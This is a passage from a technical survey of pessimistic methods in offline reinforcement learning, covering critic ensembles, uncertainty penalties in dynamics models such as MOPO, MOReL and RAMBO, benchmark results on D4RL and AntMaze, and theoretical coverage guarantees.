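Ghasemipour's group then changed two lines of code to give the critics shared targets, computed from either the minimum or a lower confidence bound. Both versions failed completely on the medium and large mazes, with four critics and with 64. On the Gym tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), the shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single critic. With four critics, the shared minimum matched MSG, according to the paper's main text. When the number of critics rose to 64, its scores dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's hardly changed.

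### Conflicting results on locomotion

The drop with 64 critics seems to contradict SAC-N, which used shared minimums over as many as 500 critics and beat CQL on the same three robots. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, a 2022 paper on training these ensembles faster, added a harder robot, Ant, whose observations and actions have 119 dimensions in total. SAC-N with 50 critics scored 121.5 on Ant's medium data.

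An and colleagues tuned the number of critics for each dataset, while Ghasemipour's comparison used 64 everywhere. SAC-N needed only ten critics on HalfCheetah, and *RORL* (2022), which also builds on SAC with a shared minimum, found that ten gave enough pessimism there too. Going from ten to 64 adds about 0.8 standard deviations to the penalty at every step. On Hopper, 64 may have been too few, since SAC-N failed on the medium data with 50 critics but reached expert level with 500.

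The CQL term may also have interfered, since CQL itself did worse on Hopper's medium data with a large ensemble. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ghasemipour's group also tried α = 0. Unlike SAC-N, MSG imitates the dataset's actions for the first 50,000 training steps, and its actor has no entropy bonus. The Gym comparison used two random seeds per setting, compared with four for SAC-N.

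The locomotion results therefore show that the number of critics needs careful tuning when the minimum enters every target, not that shared targets are unusable. In MSG, a researcher can add critics to measure disagreement better and set the size of the penalty separately through β.

### Why shared targets fail on AntMaze

Other groups confirmed the failure in the mazes. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) could not get either SAC-N or EDAC to score above zero on AntMaze in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) also gives both methods a score of 0 on the medium and large mazes. The two teams overlap, so this is closer to one replication than two. The four-legged body is unlikely to be the obstacle, since SAC-N did well with Ant on open ground.

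The cause may be the opposite of the one in the theorem. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) argues that shared targets are too pessimistic on AntMaze and keep the agent away from unseen actions it needs. The paper's method, RO2O, uses a shared minimum for locomotion and independent targets for the mazes.

Taking the minimum at every step can make standing still look better than walking to a distant goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away is worth about 0.05 now. If the minimum is just 0.001 below the mean at each of those steps, the deductions add up to about 0.09. An agent that stands still in a spot well covered by the data avoids them.

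The shared lower confidence bound is even more prone to this problem. If the standard deviation is 0.1 everywhere and β is −4, MSG subtracts 0.4 once, but putting the same penalty into every target would eventually subtract about 40.

Benchmark scores can't show which explanation is right, because a policy can fail whether its estimated values are too high or too low. Comparing the critics' estimates with the policy's actual returns would. On present evidence, excessive pessimism is at least as likely a cause on AntMaze as a bonus, since the theorem proves only that a bonus can occur.

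Independent targets also work with a plain minimum at the end. In the two large mazes, Wen and colleagues' method, RO2O, trained the actor on the minimum of ten independent critics. It scored 61.3 on large-play and 65.3 on large-diverse before any online training, though it also imitated recorded actions and smoothed the critics' estimates.

But independent targets are not sufficient. *RORL* switched to them for AntMaze and still did poorly in the large mazes, as the comparison by Tarasov and colleagues shows:

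| Method | Large-play | Large-diverse | Average of six mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSG | 64.3 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| RORL | 16.3 | 41.0 | 65.2 |
| ReBRAC, no large ensemble | 60.4 | 54.4 | 76.8 |

These scores are for a later version of the datasets, made after users found numerous faults in the version used in MSG's original experiments. ReBRAC, the method Tarasov's group proposed, includes a penalty in both the actor's objective and the critics' targets for actions that differ from the recorded ones. Its average is close to MSG's, though its scores in the large mazes had standard deviations of about 25 across seeds. The group also found it vital to raise the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward that far away to 0.00004 of its size. Some failures on AntMaze may therefore be due more to the long delay before a reward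 than to how the critics form their targets.

### Sharing weights to save computation

Independent critics are expensive because each needs its own network. With 64 of them, MSG trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs that work well in supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed answers:

- A multi-head ensemble shares every layer except the last, which gives one estimate per member. With 64 members it ran at 88% of a single critic's speed.
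- A multi-input multi-output network takes 64 copies of the state and action together and returns 64 estimates. It ran at 61%.
- A batch ensemble shares the main weights, but each member rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer in its own way. It ran at 29%.

The batch ensemble did best of the three on the Gym tasks when each had four members. On AntMaze, all three were unreliable and failed with most settings, whether they had four members or 64.

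Sharing weights makes ensemble members less independent, even when each has its own target. Every update for one member also changes the shared layers, and an error in those layers affects all the members. This is less of a problem in supervised learning, where the training targets are fixed and the error can't enter them.

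## Penalties for disagreement between dynamics models

The dynamics models in an ensemble disagree about next states and rewards rather than about values, so designers need a way to turn several predicted states into caution. They have used three rules, which are easy to confuse:

- Planning against the worst model values a policy at its lowest return under any model in a set.
- Stopping ends a rollout, usually with a low reward, once the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold.
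- An uncertainty penalty lets the rollout continue but subtracts an amount from each predicted reward that grows with the estimated uncertainty.

Suppose a robot stands on a platform that ends just past 5 metres, and three models predict where two actions would take it.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positions (metres) | 1, 2, 3 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 |
| Return from each position | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 0 |
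| Worst model | 10 | 0 |
| Stop if positions differ by over 0.5 | stops | 6.7 |
| Mean return − 5 × standard deviation of positions | 5.9 | 6.3 |

For example, a robot's dynamics models may disagree widely about where action A leads, though the robot is safe wherever it lands, and nearly agree about action B, though one model predicts a fall. Planning against the worst model favours A because it takes the minimum over the models' values. The stopping rule and the reward penalty favour B because they depend on the predicted states, regardless of what those states are worth. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also distinguishes the stopping rule, which it attributes to the algorithm MOReL, from the reward penalty in MOPO.

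### How MOPO trains a policy

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from an online algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains soft actor-critic on short rollouts from learned models. They found that MBPO already did much better than plain SAC on fixed datasets, and added an uncertainty penalty to it. The resulting algorithm works as follows:

1. It trains seven networks on the dataset. Each outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and the reward. The five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions generate the rollouts.
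2. It draws a recorded state from the dataset, and the current policy chooses an action.
3. It picks one of the five models at random and samples a next state and reward from it.
4. It subtracts the penalty from the reward and stores the transition.
5. It continues from the predicted state until the rollout reaches its set length, which was one or five steps in the D4RL experiments.
6. It trains SAC on batches of 256 transitions, 5% of them from the dataset and the rest from rollouts.

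Short rollouts limit how much prediction errors can accumulate. The critics estimate the return after the last step, and SAC takes the minimum of its two critics' estimates, so MOPO is pessimistic about values as well as predictions.

### From model error to a lower bound

The argument for the penalty begins with an exact formula for how much a model misjudges a policy. Let W_j be the policy's expected return if the learned model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates the rest. W_0 is then the true return, and as j grows W_j approaches the return inside the model. The gap between the two is the sum of all the differences W_{j+1} − W_j, and each of these differences comes from a single transition. The result is called the telescoping lemma:

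model return − true return = γ · Ē[G(s, a)].

Here G(s, a) is the average value of the next state under the model minus its average value in the real environment, with both averages using the policy's true values. Ē is the discounted sum of G over a rollout in the model. If γ = 0.9 and G is 2 at every step, the model return is too high by 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

An agent can't calculate G, because it knows neither the true values nor the true dynamics. But it can bound G. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so

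|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) · D(s, a),

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. Yu's group also gives a version for values that change smoothly with the state, in which D becomes a distance between predicted and actual next states. That version needs an assumption about smoothness that users generally can't check.

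Now suppose the agent has an admissible error estimator, a function u(s, a) that is never below the model's true error D(s, a). Setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) and training on the penalized reward

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

guarantees that a policy's penalized return in the model is at most its true return. The required penalty can be severe. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.02 costs 1.98, almost twice the largest possible reward.

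The lower bound leads to a guarantee for the policy that MOPO learns, provided that training finds the best policy for the penalized reward:

true return of the learned policy ≥ true return of π − 2λε(π), for every policy π.

ε(π) is the total discounted u along π's rollouts. One λε(π) is the penalty itself, and the other covers the chance that the model undervalues π. For example, if one policy earns 100 with a total penalty of 5 and another earns 130 with a total penalty of 30, the learned policy must earn at least 90. The behaviour policy should have a small ε, since the model learned from its data, so the learned policy should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better.

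### The penalty MOPO actually uses

No one can compute an admissible estimator for a neural network trained on limited data. MOPO uses

u(s, a) = max over i of σᵢ(s, a),

where σᵢ is the overall size of the standard deviations that model i predicts for the next state and reward. The member that predicts the most noise therefore sets the penalty. This resembles the ensemble minimum in giving one member the decision, but it is not a minimum over values, and nothing ensures that it exceeds the model's true error. The guarantee above doesn't cover it, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They treat λ as a setting to tune.

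A penalty based on the models' predicted standard deviations doesn't measure how much the models disagree. If each model predicts a different next state with a small standard deviation, the penalty is small. If every model correctly predicts a payout of 0 or 10 with equal odds, the standard deviation is 5, and the penalty stays large however much data they are trained on. This second problem doesn't appear in the locomotion benchmarks because their dynamics are deterministic.

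Yu's group tested whether the choice of penalty mattered. The table gives average returns on two D4RL datasets and on two tasks, described below, that require new behaviour. The disagreement penalty is the largest distance between any model's mean prediction and the ensemble's average. The true-error penalty is the actual error of each prediction, measured with the simulator, which an offline agent could not use.

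| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the penalty did not raise the average return, though it cut the standard deviation across seeds from 429 to 35. The penalty mattered far more on the two new tasks. On the jumping task, the result without a penalty is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5,625. MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 on that task.

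In a separate test on the jumping task, the return was 4,166 when the penalty used the average standard deviation over the ensemble and 4,141 when it used the largest. So MOPO benefited from a penalty, but there is no sign that it benefited from basing that penalty on the most extreme member.

### MOPO's results

On D4RL, Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, SAC and BRAC-v, which uses no dynamics model and penalizes policies that move away from the behaviour policy. These are normalized scores, averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d:

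| Data | SAC | BRAC-v | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.3 | 13.5 | 14.6 | 20.2 |
| Medium | −0.9 | 53.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 |
| Medium-replay | 1.0 | 15.9 | 39.8 | 53.2 |
| Medium-expert | 1.1 | 37.6 | 24.4 | 43.9 |
| Average | 4.1 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 36.7 |

MOPO did best on the medium-replay data, which contain a variety of actions, and trailed BRAC-v badly on the medium data. Yu's group suspected that a single policy's actions are too alike to train a model that generalizes. The penalty seems to have hurt on Hopper's medium-expert data, where MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0 and MOPO scored 23.7.

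The two new tasks tested whether a policy can go beyond its data. The researchers took recordings of HalfCheetah running and recalculated the rewards to favour jumping. They did the same for Ant, rewarding it for running at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. MOPO's return on the jumping task was 4,017, more than twice the 1,809 of the best recorded episode. The best method without a dynamics model reached 1,070. On Ant the margin was small, with MOPO at 2,531, BRAC-v at 2,333 and the best recorded episode at 2,312.

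MOPO's ability to go beyond the data had limits. At 45 degrees, its return fell below that of the best recorded episode (2,571 against 3,169). At 60 degrees it was 841 against 1,954, and at 90 degrees it was negative. The penalty can discourage a policy from relying on bad predictions, but it can't make the model accurate in states unlike any in the data.

### MOReL: stopping where models disagree

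*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), developed at the same time, divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. Known pairs behave as the learned model predicts, while unknown pairs send the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

In theory, a state-action pair is known only if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In practice, Kidambi's group trained four models from different random starts and measured the largest distance between any two of their predictions. They treated a pair as unknown if this distance exceeded a threshold. A single model whose prediction is far from another's can therefore stop a rollout, just as a single critic's low estimate can keep an action from being chosen.

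Adding models can only increase the largest distance, so at a fixed threshold a larger ensemble makes MOReL more conservative. If the predictions are single numbers with independent Gaussian errors, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2c(N) standard deviations, where c(N) is the constant from the ensemble minimum. This gap is 2.1 standard deviations for four models and 3.1 for ten.

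In MOReL, the low reward matters as well as ending the rollout. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in unreliable regions, but with a reward of 0 from then on. If a task gives a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, a policy trained with this approach could learn to seek out unknown states to avoid further negative rewards. MOReL's negative reward prevents this if it is low enough.

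Kidambi and colleagues bounded how much return this caution can cost. Once there are enough data for the model to be accurate in the known region, the loss relative to the best policy is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T],

plus any error from imperfect planning, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and T is the first time the best policy would take an unknown action. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 181 if that happens at step 10, which says almost nothing because returns can only range from −100 to 100. If it happens at step 500, the bound is 1.3. MOReL can therefore be nearly optimal despite gaps in the data, as long as a good policy reaches them late.

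On the same 12 D4RL tasks, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. Its lead over MOPO was largest on Hopper's medium-expert data, where it scored 108.7 and MOPO 23.7. MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah datasets. MOReL's runs used a later version of the datasets, but MOPO still averaged only about 34 in a rerun on that version, reported in the RAMBO paper below.

Even without the HALT state, planning in the learned model often performed as well as earlier offline methods at first. But after a few hundred policy updates, returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly, a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. With the HALT state, returns rose almost steadily, and the return inside the model never substantially exceeded the return in the real environment.

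Yu's group argued for a penalty over a hard stop because a penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The benchmark results don't support this argument, but the two algorithms differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of this choice.

### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) plans against the worst plausible model instead of estimating uncertainty. A model counts as plausible if its predictions on the dataset are close, on average, to those of the best-fitting model. Where there are no data, plausible models can predict almost anything. If the true environment is one of the plausible models, a policy's value under the worst of them can't exceed its true value.

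Searching the whole set is infeasible, so RAMBO turns the problem into a game. The policy learns to raise its return in the model, while the model learns to lower it. The model minimizes

λ · (value of the policy in the model) − (log-likelihood of the dataset),

with λ usually set to 0.0003. Suppose that, after an unseen action, the model gives equal odds of staying upright, worth 10, and falling, worth 2. The average is 6, so an update makes the upright outcome less likely and the fall more likely. If the dataset contains that action and the robot stayed upright, the log-likelihood term pushes back, because predicting a fall would fit the data worse.

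RAMBO averaged 68.9 over the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, compared with 64.4 for MOReL and 64.0 for CQL. Without the adversary (λ = 0), it averaged 57.9, though on some datasets this setting worked best. RAMBO did worse than most of its competitors on medium-expert data.

The version without an adversary scored 23 points more than the rerun of MOPO, even though its only precautions against model errors are short rollouts and SAC's usual critics. Both methods train SAC inside learned models, so other choices, such as rollout length and starting from a policy that imitates the data, can matter more than MOPO's penalty.

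All these methods did poorly in AntMaze. MOPO and MOReL scored 0 in all six mazes, and RAMBO averaged 11, compared with 63 for IQL, which uses no dynamics model. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based policies may be too aggressive and run into walls. If so, the penalties did not stop the policies from relying on wrong predictions near walls. SAC-N probably did poorly in the same mazes for the opposite reason, because it was too cautious.

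### Using the k most pessimistic models

A worst-case rule can discard useful information from the rest of the ensemble. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, average several pessimistic models instead. Their method, PhyB, draws N models from a larger pool. For each state and action, it calculates qᵢ, the average value of the next state that model i predicts, and keeps the k models with the lowest qᵢ. The target is

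r + γ · Σ αᵢqᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(−qᵢ/λ).

With k = 1, this is the ensemble minimum applied to models at every step. The standard settings are N = 10, k = 5 and λ = 0.33.

Suppose the five lowest values are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.5. The weights are about 37%, 27%, 20%, 11% and 4%, and the weighted average is 9.94, between the minimum of 9.8 and the plain mean of 10.08. The result depends on the scale of the values, so if the gaps were ten times as wide, the model with the lowest value would get 95% of the weight and the average would be only 0.05 above the minimum. A setting that looks moderate can therefore act almost like the worst-case rule when the models disagree strongly.

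Lin's group proved that, on average, PhyB's values fall as N grows and rise as k grows. They then varied both settings on medium-expert data:

| N, k | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 8, 5 | 118.1 | 114.7 | 112.2 |
| 12, 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |
| 10, 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |
| 10, 8 | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |

The best results came from using all five models, the least cautious setting in the table. With data this good, discarding the more optimistic models only lowered the score.

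PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 68.0 for RAMBO and 65.1 for MOReL. SAC-N and EDAC, which the comparison left out, had averaged 84.5 and 85.2 on the same datasets without a dynamics model. When PhyB used a single model from the pessimistic group instead of the weighted average, its score fell from 109.4 to 97.6 on Hopper's medium data and from 95.5 to 81.3 on Walker2d's.

Lin and colleagues also tried a task with real randomness, in which an agent sells a currency while the exchange rate fluctuates. PhyB scored 101.6, RAMBO 99.6 and MOPO 64.7. A penalty that treats noise as danger would be expected to produce a low score like MOPO's, but it may not be the cause, since COMBO, a model-based method that doesn't estimate uncertainty, scored even lower, at 55.0.

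### MOBILE: disagreement about targets

In the platform example, MOPO's and MOReL's rules went wrong because they compared predicted positions when only the edge mattered. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun et al., 2023) introduced MOBILE, which compares the targets that the models' predictions lead to. For a given state and action, each dynamics model predicts a next state, and the algorithm computes a target from the critic's value for that state. It then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of these targets from the target it uses for training.

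On the platform, all three models give action A a return of 10, so MOBILE would subtract nothing. For action B, the returns of 10, 10 and 0 have a standard deviation of 4.7, so it would subtract a lot. Action A therefore ranks above action B, as it does when each action is valued by its worst model, but the size of MOBILE's penalty can be adjusted.

MOBILE's penalty depends on the critic valuing the predicted states accurately. If the critic was never trained on a fall and assigns a value of 10 to the position past the edge, the targets agree and the penalty disappears. Sun's group nevertheless found that MOBILE's measure was much closer to the true error in the targets than earlier penalties were, and reported better scores than earlier methods on most of the D4RL and NeoRL tasks they tried.

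*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong et al., 2023) also applies caution to values instead of states. Its method weights several estimates of a value by their uncertainty, then uses a lower bound on the result. Its reported average D4RL score was 116% above MOPO's and 23% above MOReL's.

### How well the penalties track real errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) checked whether the penalties are large where the models are wrong. They first trained models on one dataset and tested them on data from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They replayed each step of those policies' rollouts in the real simulator to find the true prediction error.

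The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error, where 1 means the penalty orders the errors perfectly. The ensemble standard deviation combines the noise each model predicts with the differences between the models' mean predictions.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
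| Largest pairwise distance (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One model's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties performed similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead. On HalfCheetah, all three became clearly less reliable when a policy had exploited the model, which is when the agent needs them most. The two penalties based on a maximum also changed most as the number of models grew, so a researcher who adds models has to retune λ or the threshold.

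The penalties were better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting distance from the data. This can be an advantage, since a model may predict correctly in states far from any recorded one, and a policy should be allowed to visit them. Lu's group also found that errors come in spikes along a rollout rather than simply building up, and that the predicted states can become realistic again after a spike. A penalty that detects the spikes therefore makes longer rollouts usable.

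The researchers then used an automatic search to choose the type of penalty, its weight, the rollout length and the number of models for each D4RL dataset. The average score rose from 34.2 for their own run of MOPO to 65.2, about the same as MOReL's. The chosen rollouts were up to 47 steps long, and the penalty weights ranged from 0.2 to 39, while MOPO had originally been tested mostly with values of 1 and 5 for both settings.

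The largest gain came on Hopper's medium-expert data, where the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. For that dataset, the search found settings that used the same type of penalty as MOPO, but with a weight of 39, rollouts of 43 steps and 12 models. MOPO's poor result there therefore came from its settings, not the form of its penalty.

People using offline reinforcement learning usually can't tune like this, though Rigter's group notes that most model-based offline methods rely on some tuning in the simulator. As a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues used the same settings everywhere: 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, and a weight adjusted automatically during training. These settings averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO but well below the tuned result.

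### A penalty on a real robot

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the MOPO approach to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. In its dynamics model, RWM-O, a shared recurrent network processes the last 32 observations, and five separate output heads each predict the next observation. The penalty is the variance of the heads' mean predictions, so it measures disagreement directly, unlike MOPO's penalty. The heads share most of their weights, which could lead them to make similar errors, but in the paper's tests the variance rose with the prediction error over long rollouts.

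The policy learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update. Li's group calls the combination MOPO-PPO. Its rollouts last 100 steps, far longer than MOPO's, and its policy training does not mix in recorded transitions, so the policy depends heavily on the model.

The policy failed when the penalty weight was too low or too high. With a weight of 0.5 or less, it earned high rewards in the model but collided or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With a weight of 2 or more, the robot stood still or barely moved. With a weight of 1, it walked well. The workable range was therefore narrow, and it could not be found from rewards inside the model, because these were highest when the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

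The same method outperformed MOPO and versions without a penalty on simulated tasks with a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D. The penalty mattered most for walking. On the arm, good data coverage was often enough to keep the versions without a penalty from failing.

The researchers also collected 180,000 transitions, about an hour of data, from the physical robot and trained a walking policy that ran on the hardware. The main text describes this as learning without a physics simulator, but according to the appendix, the penalty was not enough for fully stable training on real data alone. The recordings came from an expert policy that never fell, and they lacked labels for when the feet and knees touched the ground, which the model needs to predict contacts and calculate rewards. Adding simulated data with those labels made the policies more stable.

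## What pessimism provably guarantees

MOPO's lower bound is one case of a general argument that applies to any pessimistic estimate, whether it comes from critics, dynamics models or counts of past visits. Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, L(π) a pessimistic estimate of that return, and π̂ the policy with the highest L. Then for any comparison policy π:

1. J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), because the estimate never exceeds the true return.
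2. L(π̂) ≥ L(π), because π̂ has the highest estimate.
3. Therefore J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

The learned policy can lose to the comparison policy by at most the amount by which L undervalues the comparison policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, introduce the argument with a one-step choice between actions, as in this example:

| Action | True mean reward | Estimate | Lower bound |
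|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8.2 | 7 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 1 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate chooses C and loses 5 compared with A. A pessimistic agent picks B and loses 0.5, which is within the guaranteed limit of 8 − 7 = 1. The lower bound for C could be −100 without changing this limit, because the guarantee is weakened by undervaluing every good action, not by undervaluing bad ones.

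### Covering one good policy instead of all of them

An agent without pessimism needs accurate estimates for every policy it might choose, because one large overestimate is enough to mislead it. A pessimistic agent only needs an accurate estimate for one good policy, provided it doesn't overestimate the rest. For methods that choose from a finite set of value functions F and a finite set of policies Π, Jiang and Xie bound the loss, up to a constant factor, by

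V_max/(1 − γ) · √(C · log(|F||Π|/δ)/n).

V_max is the largest possible return, n is the number of recorded transitions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the coverage ratio introduced earlier, which compares a policy's visits with the data. It is the highest ratio of any policy in Π without pessimism, but only the comparison policy's ratio with it.

Suppose an agent makes 20 binary choices in a row, and every sequence of choices leads to a different state. Whatever the dataset, at least one of the 2²⁰ policies has a ratio of about a million or more. But if a tenth of the data comes from a good policy, that policy's ratio is at most 10. The amount of data needed for a given bound is proportional to C, so pessimism reduces the amount needed in this example by a factor of about 100,000.

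The guarantee holds against any comparison policy that the data cover, even if they don't cover the best policy.

An agent usually can't build L the obvious way, by subtracting a larger error margin for policies with poorer coverage, because coverage depends on the dynamics, which are unknown. Researchers have found three main ways to build L without calculating coverage.

### Penalties for rarely tried actions

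*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) presents pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), an algorithm that subtracts a penalty from each action's value at every step. This penalty reverses the sign of the bonus that many online algorithms add to the values of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the target for every state-action pair and subtracts b(s, a), a margin large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. If the estimated target is 6 and b is 1, the true target is between 5 and 7. The pessimistic value is 5, so it is never too high and is at most 2 too low. Adding up these shortfalls along the comparison policy's path gives

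loss ≤ 2 · (expected discounted sum of b along the comparison policy's path).

Jiang and Xie give a formula for the penalty b when values are a linear function of known features. When every state-action pair has its own table entry, the formula reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data and β sets the confidence level. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.1 for a pair with 99 visits and 0.5 for a pair with three. If the comparison policy only uses pairs with 99 visits and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 2. With 9,999 visits to each pair, the bound falls to 0.2.

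The constants in real guarantees are much larger. The algorithm in Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, uses a penalty that depends on how much the values of the possible next states vary. The algorithm never values an action below what that action would be worth if it led to the worst state. For a problem with 10 states, two actions, 10,000 samples, γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, it values any action with 192 or fewer samples as if that action led to the worst state.

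Zurek's group proved that, for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, single-policy coverage of long-run behaviour is not enough in general, no matter how much data there is. Suppose a robot has to leave its dock before it can patrol a building. A good policy spends almost no time at the dock in the long run, so a dataset could cover the policy's long-run behaviour perfectly without showing how to leave. Adding a limited number of samples from the states the policy only passes through is sufficient, and this number doesn't have to grow as the agent aims for a smaller loss.

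LCB-Q brings count-based pessimism to Q-learning. It subtracts a penalty from each target, and the penalty shrinks as the agent sees the state-action pair more often, so it doesn't need a model of the environment. Avoiding a model saves memory but may require more data. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), model-based methods can learn from the smallest possible number of samples even when data are very scarce, while standard versions of Q-learning sometimes need more. It is still an open question whether any model-free method can match model-based methods in every case and still save memory.

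### The lowest value that fits the data

PEVI's penalties accumulate along the path, like those of an ensemble that takes its minimum at every step. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism only once, to the value of the starting state. For each policy, its method keeps every candidate value function that fits the recorded transitions closely enough, and L is the lowest starting value among them. In the earlier example of a plan that gives a reward of 10 at either step 1 or step 2, L is 10, whereas taking the minimum at each step gave 0.

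Even a correct function doesn't match random outcomes exactly, so a function's error alone doesn't show whether it fits. For a slot machine that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct value of 5 has a mean squared error of 25, and a wrong value of 6 has an error of 26. The method therefore subtracts the lowest error of any candidate function, leaving 0 for the correct value and 1 for the wrong one.

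This approach gives the single-policy bound above under two assumptions about the set of candidate functions. The set must include the true Q-values of every policy the agent might choose, so that the minimum can't exceed the true return. It must also be complete for the comparison policy, meaning that expected targets computed from any candidate's next-state values also form a function in the set. PEVI needs a stronger form of completeness, because subtracting a penalty from a candidate can produce a function outside the set. When values are linear in d features and there are few actions, Xie and colleagues' bound requires about 1/d as much data as an earlier penalty-based bound.

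### The worst plausible model

A similar method works with dynamics models. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) keep the models that fit the data well and choose the policy whose worst-case return across those models is highest. RAMBO, described above, approximates this rule with neural networks. If the true dynamics are among the candidate models, Uehara and Sun's algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover, and the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the complexity of the set of models.

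The same paper proves a guarantee for an algorithm that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior distribution (the probabilities of the models given the data) and improves the policy slightly inside that model, without taking a minimum. This guarantee also requires only partial coverage, but it holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, whereas the worst-case rule's guarantee holds for each environment separately.

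Maximizing the worst-case return can make an agent abandon a policy that already works. Suppose the behaviour policy would earn 10 under one plausible model and 2 under another, while an alternative would earn 3 under both. The worst-case rule picks the alternative, which earns 7 less than the behaviour policy if the first model is right. Jiang and Xie describe a variant that maximizes the worst-case *improvement* over a reference policy. With the behaviour policy as the reference, the alternative's worst-case improvement is −7 and the behaviour policy's is 0, so the agent keeps the behaviour policy. As long as the true model is in the set of plausible models, this variant never does worse than the reference policy.

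### Choosing a policy or choosing a function

All three methods estimate the value of a policy pessimistically and then choose the policy with the highest estimate. Some value-based methods reverse the order. They find the function whose *best* action has the lowest value, then take that action. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, call the first approach policy-centric pessimism and the second value-centric pessimism. They give an example in which the two lead to different decisions:

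| | Action x | Action y | Best action's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Function 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Worst case | 0.49 | 0 | |

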